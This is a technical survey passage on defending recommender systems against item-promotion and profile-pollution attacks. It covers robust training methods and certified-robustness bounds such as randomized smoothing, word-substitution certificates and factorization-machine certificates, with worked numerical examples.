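| Training | REAP's gain, in points | NDCG@10 | Change in NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2 | 0.0475 | – | 0.1133 |
| Ignoring random edits | 23.3 | 0.0463 | −3% | 0.1152 |
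| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 0.0413 | −13% | 0.1418 |
| Strategic training | 16.4 | 0.0409 | −14% | 0.1135 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 0.0304 | −36% | 0.1485 |

The undefended gain here is 29.2 points, while the headline figure for REAP on SigLIP is 32.0. The headline figure comes from a model that ranks videos by their packaging alone, whereas the model used here also takes in an average of each video's frames. The defences in the table start from this second model, so comparing their results with 32.0 would overstate their effect by about three points. The choice of model also affects how well a defence works. On the packaging-only model, quality limits restricted AMR and UAT-MC to a perturbation of 0.02, compared with 0.1 in the table, and the gain stayed at 30.4 and 30.2 points respectively.

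AMR seems to lose too much accuracy on established videos for what it gains, but it improved the ranking of new ones by 31%. It seems to have learned to rely on the video instead of its packaging. When half the footage was changed to suit an audience, the video rose 24.6 points with that audience under AMR, compared with 9.8 under ordinary training. AMR's loss is still surprising, because Wang and colleagues selected settings whose validation NDCG was within 5% of the packaging-only model's, yet on the test data AMR scored 0.0304 and the packaging-only model scored 0.0400.

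How much ranking accuracy strategic training loses also depends on the set-up. Halving the weight of the penalty on score changes gave an NDCG@10 of 0.0455 and a gain of 17.2 points. This is nearly the same protection as the setting in the table, but NDCG falls by about 4% instead of 14%. With a hybrid ranker that also learns identifiers for established videos, strategic training cut the gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points and lowered NDCG only from 0.0530 to 0.0524. A platform should therefore measure this trade-off on its own ranker before rejecting robust training as too damaging to accuracy.

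### Unseen edits and honest creators

To check whether a model trained on REAP's edits had simply memorized the captions, Wang and colleagues attacked it with keywords and fonts kept out of training. These edits gained 17.9 points on the undefended model and 10.0 after strategic training. This 44% reduction matched the one for familiar edits, so the defence generalized beyond the keywords and fonts used in training. However, the test used the same kinds of operation, such as captions and hashtags, and did not include a new type of edit.

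AMR and UAT-MC appear to fail this test, with gains of 18.9 and 19.5 points, but Wang and colleagues don't state which model or perturbation size these rows use. If the rows come from the packaging-only model, where neither defence did much against REAP, they aren't evidence of a specific weakness to unseen edits.

A defence can also hurt creators who have done nothing wrong. Another test has a creator repeat a video's title on its cover, and measures how the video's rank changes among people who really commented on it. The video fell by 6.7 points under strategic training and by 10.3 under ordinary training, so the defence reduced the penalty, although Wang and colleagues count the 6.7-point fall against it. Under AMR and UAT-MC the video fell by less than a point, though it is again unclear which versions were tested.

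The serious harm came from a variant of strategic training that penalized only rises in score. The model learned to mark down any cover or title that looked edited. REAP's held-out edits then lost 22.7 points, but the honest creator lost 39.6. Penalizing changes in both directions removes this shortcut. A tester who sees a negative attack gain should check what happens to harmless edits before reporting it as a success. Wang and colleagues tested only one harmless edit, and subtitles, crops and colour correction remain untested.

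### Mixing similar items in a user's history

Histories need a different kind of perturbation, because an attacker has to replace one whole item with another. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who replaces items in real users' histories, for instance through malware. The attacker knows the model and may replace one item, or two on MovieLens-1M. Each replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original, so that the history still looks plausible.

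The attack picks the item whose vector has the largest gradient with respect to the target's predicted probability. It shifts that vector in the direction that raises the probability, then replaces the item with the permitted catalogue item whose vector is closest in direction to the shifted one. On Amazon beauty products, where the average history has nine items, this raised the target's HR@10 on the recommender SASRec from 0.139 to 0.335. Both figures are probably inflated because the recommender ranked a short list of candidates rather than all 12,101 products.

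Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling, the first of their two defences, trains the model on blends of similar items. It gathers each item's neighbours (items with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5) and their neighbours. It then draws random positive weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution and replaces the item's vector with the weighted average of the gathered items' vectors. For example, with neighbours at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model trains on (0.86, 0.34), which is not the vector of any real item. Training replaces half the items in each history this way.

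The second defence searches for a harmful blend instead of drawing one at random. It starts with all the weight on the original item and takes three gradient steps that shift weight towards the items in the catalogue that most increase the loss. After each step, it sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

Across four recommenders and five data sets, the attack raised the target's HR@10 by an average of 14.2 percentage points without a defence, 9.4 with Dirichlet sampling and 8.2 with the searched blends. Dirichlet sampling did not always help. For the recommender NARM on MovieLens-20M, the rise was 6.6 points without a defence and 7.9 with Dirichlet sampling. Popular targets were harder to protect. The searched blends removed 74% of the attack's effect on NDCG for the least popular third of items but only 27% for the most popular third.

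These searched blends had little effect on accuracy. Average NDCG@10 fell by 4% for NARM and by 1.5% for a recommender called Locker, and it rose slightly for the other two.

### Why robust training is not a certificate

Every method here trains against an attack that only approximates the worst case. In the worked example, the gradient step cut the clicked item's lead to 0.2492, but the worst permitted change to the three vectors cuts it to 0.2485. The gap is tiny because the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance. For a deep ranker, the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so the size of the gap is unknown. A low loss under the approximate attack therefore does not prove an upper bound on the damage. The loss is also averaged over training pairs, so it can be low even if a few items remain easy to promote.

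The same problem affects substitutions. For a history of nine beauty products, one substitution allows at most about 109,000 altered histories, so a tester with enough time could try them all for a single user. Two substitutions in a MovieLens-1M history of 200 films allow about 230 billion. Instead of trying every altered history, Yue and colleagues follow one gradient, and a simpler attack did slightly better than theirs on one combination of recommender and data set. They leave certified defences to future work.

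Even an exact maximum would cover only the perturbations in the assumed set, and UAT-MC's ball of radius 0.1 is too small to contain typical edits to covers and titles. Strategic training uses real edits, but only 12 for each video and audience, while REAP's captions and hashtags alone allow about 319,000 combinations. Dirichlet sampling draws blends from a region that has the real substitutes at its corners, but when there are many neighbours, most blends fall near the middle. A proof covering the entire region would include the corners, but random sampling guarantees nothing about them.

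Training can include a proof of robustness if it minimizes an upper bound on the loss instead of an estimate from an attack. Certified training of factorization machines, which score pairs of input features, works this way. Recommenders built on large language models are further from such guarantees. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, concludes that most methods for making these systems robust "remain largely empirical" and lists provable robustness among the open problems. Many of the defences it reviews use another language model to detect suspicious users or altered text. Attackers also have new inputs to manipulate, including the memories that some recommendation agents store about their users.

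## Choosing a certificate when the inputs are discrete

The upper bound required for a certificate is easiest to derive for images, because they can change gradually. Clicks, identifiers and words change in discrete steps, so they require different methods.

### A bound for pictures

In VBPR's score, the picture x matters only through the term θ · EΦ(x), where θ is the user's visual vector, E is a matrix and Φ is the image encoder. If a seller adds a perturbation δ to the picture, the score changes by

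(Eᵀθ) · (Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x))

An inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose also that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Then

change in score ≤ ‖Eᵀθ‖ · L · ‖δ‖₂

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Other items' scores don't depend on this picture, so the altered item can overtake only items whose lead is no larger than the bound. Counting those items for each user gives a certified limit on how far the altered item can rise in that user's ranking.

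For example, suppose ‖Eᵀθ‖ and L are both 1 and an item trails tenth place by 2 points. No perturbation shorter than 2 can put it in the top ten. Liu and Larson's image attacks used much longer perturbations. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, their limit of ε = 32 lets each of an image's 150,528 values change by up to 32/255, so the L2 length can reach (32/255) × √150,528, or about 48.7. To rule out every perturbation of that length, the encoder would need an L below 0.041.

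The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product grows quickly. Fifty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 give a bound of about 640 million. The true constant is usually far smaller, since few inputs undergo the maximum stretch in every layer, but computing it exactly for a large network is generally infeasible.

### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

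Randomized smoothing needs no information about the layers. The platform adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the model on many noisy copies and uses the majority answer. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ and every other answer has a probability of at most p₂. By the formula in *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, no perturbation shorter than

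r = (σ/2) · (G⁻¹(p₁) − G⁻¹(p₂))

changes the majority answer. G(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and G⁻¹ is its inverse.

For item promotion, the question can be whether the target is outside a user's top ten. This has only two possible answers, so the formula simplifies to r = σ · G⁻¹(p₁). If σ = 0.5 and the target stays outside on 99% of copies, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

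The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so smoothing works with any classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. The method also applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled score. If the average is p, a perturbation δ can raise it to at most G(G⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 can raise an average of 0.30 to at most 0.68. In both cases, the guarantee covers the smoothed model, so the platform has to deploy that model instead of the original.

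Published radii are far too small for the image attacks. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) could certify 13.8% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, at an L2 distance of 2.65 with Gaussian noise. In *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) could certify none at a distance of 3.87. The perturbation in Liu and Larson's attack can be 13 times that distance. Even at ε = 4, where their insider attack on VBPR was still effective, the perturbation can reach 6.1.

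The zero at 3.87 is partly due to sampling. Jia and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and wanted 99.9% confidence. Even if the model gave every copy the same label, they could conclude only that p₁ was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The largest σ they tried was 1, so they could not have certified a radius of 3.87 for any model. A radius of 48.7 would need σ = 12.8, and since pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that strong would obscure the image.

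A certificate at that radius would be undesirable anyway. A perturbation of length 48.7 can also change every value in a 56-by-56-pixel square by half the full range, which is enough to paste in a small picture of another product. A useful recommender should be able to respond to that edit. A faint change to the whole picture can have the same L2 size, so L2 distance poorly represents what a seller can do without shoppers noticing.

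### Why gradients fail for clicks and words

A gradient describes the effect of a fractional change in the input, but a click cannot change by a fraction. Suppose that giving one item a weight t in a user's history raises the target's score by 5 · max(0, t − 0.4). Neural networks often contain units of this shape, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. The slope at t = 0 is zero, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect is zero, but a click moves t to 1 and raises the score by 3. A Lipschitz bound uses the steepest slope between 0 and 1, which is 5, so the bound is sound but well above the true change.

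The slope can also overestimate the effect of a click. In a recommender that averages the vectors of four clicked items, adding a fifth item with weight t moves the average t/(4 + t) of the way towards that item's vector. Extrapolating from the slope at t = 0 gives a quarter of the way for a real click (t = 1), but the average moves only a fifth.

Gradients also miss interactions between added items. Suppose a camping recommender raises the target's score by

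0.1a + 0.1b + 1.5ab

where a is 1 if the history contains a tent, b is 1 if it contains a sleeping bag, and both are otherwise 0. If the history contains neither, each slope is 0.1, because the product ab contributes nothing while the other item is absent. The two slopes predict a rise of 0.2 from adding both, but the actual rise is 1.7.

Switching from clicks to embeddings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a user's history contains an item with the vector (1, 0), and an attacker can replace it only with an item whose vector is (0.8, 0.6). The two vectors are about 0.63 apart, so a certificate for all vectors within 0.5 of the first covers no real replacement. Increasing the radius to that distance covers the swap, but also many vectors that belong to no item. If the target's score includes the inner product of the history item's vector with (0.6, −0.8), the real swap lowers the score by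 0.6, but other vectors within the larger radius can raise it by up to about 0.63.

The bound can become meaningless when vectors have many dimensions. Unrelated vectors then tend to be nearly at right angles, and two vectors of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart. A ball with that radius allows the inner product with another vector of length 1 to rise by 1.41, but if the product starts at 0, it can't exceed 1 for any real item whose vector has length 1. Work on this problem continues, for example in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which concerns inputs restricted to a permitted set.

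Trying every real change is rarely possible either. With 4,082 items to choose from, an attacker who adds three has about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ choices. At 100,000 histories per second, a recommender would need 31 hours to check them all for one user, and about 3,000 years if the attacker added five items.

L0 distance counts changed entries, which avoids points that match no real input but treats all changes alike. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack* notes that a single discrete attribute, such as a keyword in a document, can carry far more meaning than one pixel's intensity. Replacing "red" with "crimson" in an item's title counts as one change, and so does replacing the brand name. A platform may therefore need to list the permitted changes instead of just limiting their number.

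### Relaxing to a problem that has a solution

Attackers find strong attacks through relaxation, which treats discrete inputs as continuous, for example by allowing fractional clicks when designing fake accounts. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) applies relaxation to categorical data in general.

A certificate can also use relaxation, but it doesn't need to end with a real history. The fractional histories include all the real ones, so the highest score among them is at least as high as the true worst case. This gives a sound bound if the platform can find the exact maximum or prove an upper limit on it. A gradient search that stops at a high-scoring fractional history doesn't establish a bound, because another one may score higher.

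Suppose an attacker may add two of three items, a, b and c, and each pair in the history raises the target's score by 1. The true worst case is an increase of 1, because the attacker can add only one pair. The fractional problem, which lets each item have a weight between 0 and 1, is hard to solve in general because it contains the products ab, ac and bc. Replacing each product with the smaller of its two values gives a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The smaller value equals the product when both values are 0 or 1 and is never below it in between, so the result is still an upper bound. The best fractional solution gives each item a weight of 2/3, so each pair contributes 2/3 and the bound is 2.

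No attack succeeds whether the target trails by 2.5 or by 1.5, but the relaxation's bound proves this only for 2.5. The method works best when the relaxed problem closely follows the model, so it suits models with simple formulas. The certificate for factorization machines uses such a relaxation.

### Smoothing with random flips

Lee and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to discrete inputs. Their method keeps each entry with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. For click data, where each entry is 0 or 1, this means flipping each entry with probability 1 − α. The recommender processes many such copies of a user's history, and the certificate guarantees that the majority answer stays the same if at most r entries of the history are changed.

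To see how the proof works, let α = 0.8 and suppose the target is outside the top ten on 95% of the random copies of a real history. An attacker adds one click on item j. Item j is missing from 80% of random copies of the real history and 20% of random copies of the attacked history. Apart from item j, the two sets of copies follow the same distribution.

The recommender could be any model consistent with the 95% figure. The worst case is a model that keeps the target out on every copy without item j, because those copies become rare after the attack. Those copies account for 80 of the 95 percentage points, so the other 15 must come from the 20% of copies that contain item j, which means the target stays out on three-quarters of them. After the attack, copies without item j contribute 20 points and copies with it contribute three-quarters of 80, or 60. The target still stays out on at least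 80% of copies, so the majority answer can't change.

If the attacker changes two entries, the copies fall into three groups:

| Changed entries that have their original value in the copy | Share before the attack | Share after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 4% |
| One | 32% | 32% |
| Neither | 4% | 64% |

The worst model's 95 points again come from the top of the table, with 64 from the first row and 31 from the second. After the attack, these add up to only 4 + 31 = 35%, so the certificate fails. It would hold only if the target stayed out on more than 96.9% of copies before the attack.

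This bound is tight if nothing is known about the model, because some model reaches it. It can still be loose for a particular model. Lee and colleagues tested a network that reads handwritten digits as black-and-white pixels. They could certify a correct answer for 92.1% of digits against one changed pixel and 77.4% against two. When they tried every possible change, the answer stayed correct for 95.4% and 92.6% of digits.

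The exact worst case can be computed for a special kind of decision tree that uses each input at most once. In a test on molecules with 1,024 yes-or-no features, the general bound on the tree's predicted probability differed from the exact worst case by an average of 0.36 when one feature was changed and 0.40 when two were. A certificate that uses a recommender's structure can therefore be much more useful than one that treats the recommender as a black box.

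On ImageNet, random replacement certified 53.8% of photographs against one changed colour value and 17.6% against seven. Gaussian noise certified 37.2% and 13.8%. A discrete method handles a few large changes better, but seven colour values are a tiny part of a photograph.

### Treating clicks and gaps differently

Random flips suit black-and-white images of digits better than shopping histories. A user who has clicked 20 of 4,082 items has 4,062 empty entries. Flipping 1% of those adds about 40 false clicks, twice the number of real ones.

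*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) describes the same problem in graphs. In a network of 2,810 scientific papers, flipping 1% of the possible links would add about 28 random links per paper, while the average paper has six real ones. The proposed solution uses separate probabilities for deleting an existing entry (p₋) and adding a new one (p₊), so that deletions can be common and additions rare.

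The table gives results for both methods for the user with 20 clicks. Each percentage is the share of random copies on which the target must stay outside the top ten before the platform can certify that planted clicks won't move it into the top ten.

| | Flip 20% | Flip 1% | Delete 80%, add 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks left, on average | 16 | 19.8 | 4 |
| False clicks added, on average | 812 | 41 | 0.4 |
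| Share needed for 1 planted click | 87.5% | 99.5% | 62.5% |
| Share needed for 2 | 96.9% | 99.995% | 78.1% |
| Share needed for 3 | 99.2% | over 99.9999% | 97.6% |
| Share needed for 5 | 99.7% | over 99.9999% | 99.97% |

Flipping 1% of entries adds so many false clicks that they far outnumber the real ones. It also can't certify against two planted clicks from 100,000 samples, because even a unanimous result only proves a share of at least 99.993%, which is too low. Separate probabilities for adding and deleting clicks work much better, but the recommender then has to rank items from about four real clicks. It may rank badly for users with varied tastes, so the platform should measure accuracy on the random copies before choosing a deletion rate.

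Random deletion is also useful when the clicks may already have been planted. Suppose the platform only deletes clicks, each with probability 0.8, and the target appears in the top ten on a share p of the copies. If r of the clicks are fake, a copy loses all of them with probability 0.8^r, and it is then indistinguishable from a copy of the clean history. The target would therefore have won the majority without the fake clicks as long as

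p > 1 − 0.5 × 0.8^r

For ten fake clicks, p must exceed 94.6%, and the platform doesn't need to know which clicks are fake. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest interpreting the certificate this way for graphs, because attackers usually find it easier to add links than to remove them.

The experiments also show that deletions are much easier to certify than additions. For a graph neural network called GCN, flipping 10% of all features certified two changes on average. Deleting 60% and adding 1% certified an average of 10.0 deletions and 3.4 additions. With 80% deletion, the averages were 12.7 and 4.9. Changes to links were generally harder to certify than changes to features. Added links were the hardest, because most nodes have so few real links that a handful of new ones can outweigh them.

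Lee and colleagues needed about four days to compute the thresholds for each noise level and number of changes on ImageNet-sized images. Bojchevski and colleagues noticed that only the entries the attacker changes affect the calculation, so for r changed clicks they need only r + 1 groups of copies, however large the catalogue is. The two-entry table above uses this shortcut.

### Certifying places in a list

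A recommender returns a list, so an item can lose some support and still appear. Jia and colleagues directly certify that an item stays in the list despite such a loss, using randomized ablation. The method makes copies of an input with d features, each keeping e randomly chosen features and hiding the rest. The model predicts one answer for each copy, and the smoothed model returns the k most common answers.

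If an attacker changes r features, a copy includes at least one of them with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e)

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e features from d. All other copies stay the same, so the attacker controls at most a share Δ of the votes.

If a user has 50 clicks and each copy keeps ten of them, one replaced click gives Δ = 0.2. Say item A gets 45% of the votes and its closest rivals get 20%, 15% and 10%. In the worst case, A falls to 25% and the attacker can give the lost 20 points to rivals. If the strongest rival gets them all, it rises to 40%, so A can lose first place. To push A out of the top three, the attacker must lift all three rivals above it. But they would have only 65% between them, an average of 21.7%, so at least one would stay below A's 25%. A is therefore certified to stay in the top three, but not in first place.

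Jia and colleagues proved that, for lists of more than one answer, no method that uses the same ablation and knows nothing about the model can certify more than one more changed feature than this certificate does. On ImageNet, they kept 1,000 of each photograph's 50,176 pixels and certified that the correct label would stay in the top three for 69.2% of photographs if an attacker changed five pixels. A Gaussian certificate converted to the same setting gave 9.0%.

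The result protects an item from being pushed out of a list, but a platform worried about promotion wants to keep an item from getting in. The same votes can certify this, but only under a strict condition. To keep out a target with no votes, the last item on the list needs more than 2Δ of the votes, because the attacker could move Δ from that item to the target. In a list of ten, the last item has at most 10% of the votes, so Δ must be below 0.05. With 50 clicks and one replacement, each copy could keep only two clicks.

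An easier method is to have the model produce a whole list for every copy and count how often the target appears. Since the attacker controls only a share Δ of the copies, the target's share of the lists can rise by at most Δ. With ten of 50 clicks kept and one replaced, that is 20 percentage points. If the platform shows each user one of these random lists, the user's chance of seeing the target can also rise by at most Δ, and this bound has no sampling error.

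### Certifying text against word swaps

For text, *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) certifies search rankings when an attacker may replace any words in a document with synonyms. Its method, CertDR, makes random copies of each document by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of similar words that includes the original. It then ranks documents by their copies' average relevance score, which lies between 0 and 1.

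If two synonyms have nearly the same list, replacing one with the other hardly changes the random copies. CertDR measures the overlap between the lists and takes the smallest value for each word. It multiplies these values for all the words the attacker may change and subtracts the product from 1. An attack can't raise the average score by more than the result. For two words with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

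The limit grows with the length of the text. For ten words with an overlap of 0.9 each, it is 0.65, which is too large to be of much use. Wu and colleagues allow the attacker to change every word, and their test passages average 58 words. Keeping the limit to 0.1 for a passage of that length requires an average overlap of about 0.998, so nearly every word must either have no synonyms or have the same synonym list as each of its synonyms.

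CertDR certifies the top K results for a query if the score gap between places K and K + 1 exceeds the largest limit on how far an attacker could raise any lower document's score. This check is simple, but it can fail even when no lower document could enter the top K. Suppose the document in place K scores 0.70, the next scores 0.60 with a limit of 0.02, and one far below scores 0.10 with a limit of 0.40. The check fails because the gap of 0.10 is smaller than 0.40. Yet the attacker could raise the two lower documents only to 0.62 and 0.50, so neither could enter the top K. Adding each lower document's limit to its own score and comparing the total with the score in place K would certify this list, but would require estimating more scores.

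Wu and colleagues tested the method on 200 web search queries with 100 candidates each. For passages ranked by BERT, a language model, they could certify the top result for 14.0% of queries, the top ten for 9.5% and the top 20 for 3.0%. The share can also rise as the list gets longer, from 7.5% for the top four to 15.0% for the top five, because certification depends on where the large score gaps fall. Sampling also made certification harder, because 1,000 copies per document left an error margin of 0.086, and documents with close scores could not pass.

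Smoothing also made the search results worse. On longer documents, MRR@10, which measures how near the top the first relevant result appears, fell from 0.443 to 0.364, or to 0.226 without training on randomly altered documents.

CertDR's certificate only keeps documents out of the top K, so an attack can still raise their rank below that cutoff. On passage lists that CertDR had certified, a synonym attack improved the rank of 57.4% of the documents it altered, compared with 91.4% without a defence. If K is 10, an item could still climb from 90th to 11th place, and a later change in the ranking could then move it into the top 10.

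CertDR also requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic. Their method, *RobustMask*, hides random words instead, so that the attacker may replace words with anything. They report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with CertDR's 9.5%, and cutting the synonym attack's success from 57.4% to 16.7%. MRR@10 fell by 1% to 2%. The certification rates aren't directly comparable, because CertDR allows synonym replacements for every word, while RobustMask allows any replacement for a limited number of words.

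RobustMask also certifies more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their words. The vote-counting bound above can't give this result by itself. If 30% of the words are altered and a copy keeps just two words, both are unaltered less than half the time, so the attacker could control a majority of the votes. The stronger result must therefore depend on additional information about how the model handles altered copies. Anyone relying on the 30% figure should check whether that information is proved or estimated.

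Either method could be adapted by replacing the document with a product title and the query with the user's vector. But sellers can also add words and hashtags, not just substitute words. *AdaptDel* (2025) studies smoothing by random deletion, which may suit such edits better.

### Turning a greedy search into a bound

A greedy search makes the most useful single change at each step. Normally this gives only an attack, but for some models the result also limits how much better any other attack could be. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved that the attacker's objective is submodular for some popular text classifiers, which means that each change helps less as other changes accumulate. Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

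If a greedy attack raises the target's score by 0.5, the best attack with the same number of changes can therefore raise it by at most 0.5/0.63, or 0.79. A target that trails by 0.8 is safe from any attack with that many changes.

The camping example violates the condition because the sleeping bag raises the score more once the tent has been added. Suppose a lantern alone raises the target's score by 0.3. A greedy attacker with two additions picks the lantern first and then the tent or the sleeping bag, for a total increase of 0.4. If the condition held, no two additions could raise the score by more than 0.63, but the tent and the sleeping bag together raise it by 1.7. Recommenders often learn such combinations, so a platform can't assume that its model is submodular.

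*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues) relies on a different condition, a mild smoothness constraint on the classifier. Certifying a classifier with categorical inputs is NP-hard in general, but the paper shows that greedily exploring the possible changes can do it efficiently if this constraint holds. A tester would have to establish that the recommender meets the constraint before treating the result as a certificate.

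### What has reached recommenders

Most of these methods come from image classification, graph learning and web search.

| Certificate | Changes covered | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Any few entries | Digits, photographs, molecules |
| Bojchevski and colleagues | Separate numbers of additions and deletions | Graphs, images |
| Jia and colleagues | Any few features | Photographs |
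| Wu and colleagues | Synonyms for any word | Web search |
| Liu and colleagues | Any replacement for a limited share of words | Text search |
| Bao and colleagues | Changes to categorical inputs | Data from safety-critical applications |

Jia and colleagues mention recommenders as a reason to certify top-k lists, but they tested only on images. The graph certificate may be the easiest to transfer, since it works with any graph neural network and LightGCN treats clicks as links. But it would have to cover more additions than it usually can. The attack on LightGCN that recruits real users added seven links on Gowalla and 17 on Yelp. With GCN, the certificate covered fewer than five additions on average, even for features, which are easier to certify than links.

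The amount of computation is another obstacle. Certifying one answer for each of a million users with 100,000 copies takes 100 billion runs of the model, and the platform has to repeat this for every target unless it saves the full lists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates that need less computation and come with "marginal guarantees". In statistics, that term usually means guarantees that hold on average over inputs, not for each one. A platform would need to check what the guarantee averages over.

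The certificates developed for recommenders avoid some of these problems by using more of the system's structure. The relaxation for factorization machines uses the model's formula, and certificates against fake accounts sample whole users instead of single clicks. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues took a third approach and built a video ranker whose design limits how much a cover or title can affect a score.

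## Certifying a prediction against items added to a user's history

A factorization machine (FM) scores a recommendation with a formula simple enough to bound directly. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020) built the first certificate for this model in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines*. The certificate bounds how far an attacker can move a score by adding items to a user's history.

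### The model and the attack

The model's input is a long row of zeros and ones. On Frappe, a record of the apps that 957 people used, the row has 9,464 entries. They identify the user, the app under consideration, eight facts about the situation, such as the weather and the time of day, and the apps the user has used before. The model computes

f(x) = w₀ + Σ w(i) x(i) + Σ v(i) · v(j) x(i) x(j), with the last sum over all i ≤ j

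Here x(i) is 1 if feature i is present, w(i) is its weight, and v(i) is its learned vector. When two features are present, the inner product of their vectors changes the score. The last sum also pairs each feature with itself, a term that Liu and colleagues took from earlier work on robust FMs. A positive score gives the label 1, meaning "recommend", and any other score gives −1.

The attacker may change q zeros to ones, but only in the part of the row that records the user's history, because changing the user's identifier would make the input refer to a different user.

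Let δ be the change in score that this causes. Everything that doesn't involve an added item cancels, which leaves

δ = Σ p(j) + Σ v(i) · v(j)

The first sum is over the added items, and the second is over pairs of added items, including each item paired with itself. The number p(j) is item j's own effect, which is w(j) plus the inner products of v(j) with the vectors of all features already present.

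Without the second sum, the attacker would pick the q items with the largest individual effects. The pair terms make each item's value depend on what else the attacker adds. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to subset sum, the NP-complete problem of finding numbers that add up to a given total. The problem is closer to finding the q people in a social network who have the most friendships among themselves. If every pair of friends has weight 1 and every other pair has weight 0, the best attack is that group, and no known method finds it efficiently in every large network.

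### Bounding the change

If the current label is −1, the platform needs an upper limit on δ. Liu and colleagues bound the two sums separately.

Adding up the q largest own effects solves the first sum exactly. The second sum has q(q + 1)/2 weights, one for each of the q(q − 1)/2 pairs of different items and one for each of the q pairings of an item with itself. The bound takes that many of the largest weights in the whole table of pairs, without requiring that they come from the same q items.

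The result is sound for any attack that adds q items. The sum of the added items' own effects can't exceed the sum of the q largest own effects. The attack's pair terms are q(q + 1)/2 different entries of the table, so their sum can't exceed the sum of the largest q(q + 1)/2 entries. Together, these two limits give an upper bound b on δ. If f(x) + b is zero or negative, no such attack can change the label. For an input with the label 1, the same argument uses the smallest values and gives a lower bound.

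This proof assumes that the attacker adds exactly q items. An attacker who may add fewer could do better by leaving out an item with a negative effect. To cover every attack of up to q items, a tester should count negative terms as zero in the upper limit and positive terms as zero in the lower limit.

The table of pairs has about 8.3 million entries for Frappe's 4,082 apps and 102 million for the 14,284 businesses in the Yelp data. The entries don't depend on the user, so a platform can find the largest ones once and reuse them. Reusing them makes the bound slightly looser, because it may count items a user already has, but the bound remains sound.

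### A four-item example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the second sum with four items, leaving out the pairings of an item with itself:

| Pair of items | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker who adds three items creates three pairs. The best choice is items 2, 3 and 4, which raise the score by −2 + 4 + 6 = 8. The bound is the sum of the three largest weights, 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. The pairs with those weights involve all four items, so no attack that adds only three items can include all of them.

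Splitting each pair's weight equally between its two items gives a tighter bound, which the paper doesn't use. In an attack with three items, each item has two partners, so its share can't exceed half the sum of its two largest pair weights. That limit is 0.5 for item 1, 1.5 for item 2, 4 for item 3 and 5 for item 4. The three highest limits add up to a bound of 10.5. In the full model, the platform would add each item's own effect and its pairing with itself to that item's limit before choosing the q highest. This bound is never looser than the published one, and it is exact when only one item is added.

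### The greedy attack and the undecided cases

When the bound fails to certify a prediction, an attack may or may not exist, so Liu and colleagues use a greedy search to look for one. At each step, the search calculates how much adding each remaining item to the current history would change the score, then adds the item that moves the score furthest towards the other label. It stops when the label changes or after q additions. If the label changes, the altered history proves that the prediction is not robust. The search needs at most q passes through the catalogue.

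Greedy search can miss the best attack. Suppose that item 1 in the example has an own effect of 0.1 and the others have none. The search adds item 1 first, then item 3, then item 4, for a total of 7.1, although items 2, 3 and 4 would give 8. The published bound is now 12.1. The verdict depends on the score before the attack:

| Original score | After the greedy attack | After the best attack | Upper bound | Verdict |
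|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.1 | 3 | 7.1 | Not robust |
| −7.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 4.6 | Undecided |
| −10 | −2.9 | −2 | 2.1 | Undecided |
| −13 | −5.9 | −5 | −0.9 | Certified |

One of the undecided predictions is vulnerable and the other is safe, but neither test shows which is which. The tighter bound of 10.5 would also leave both undecided, though it would certify a score of −11.

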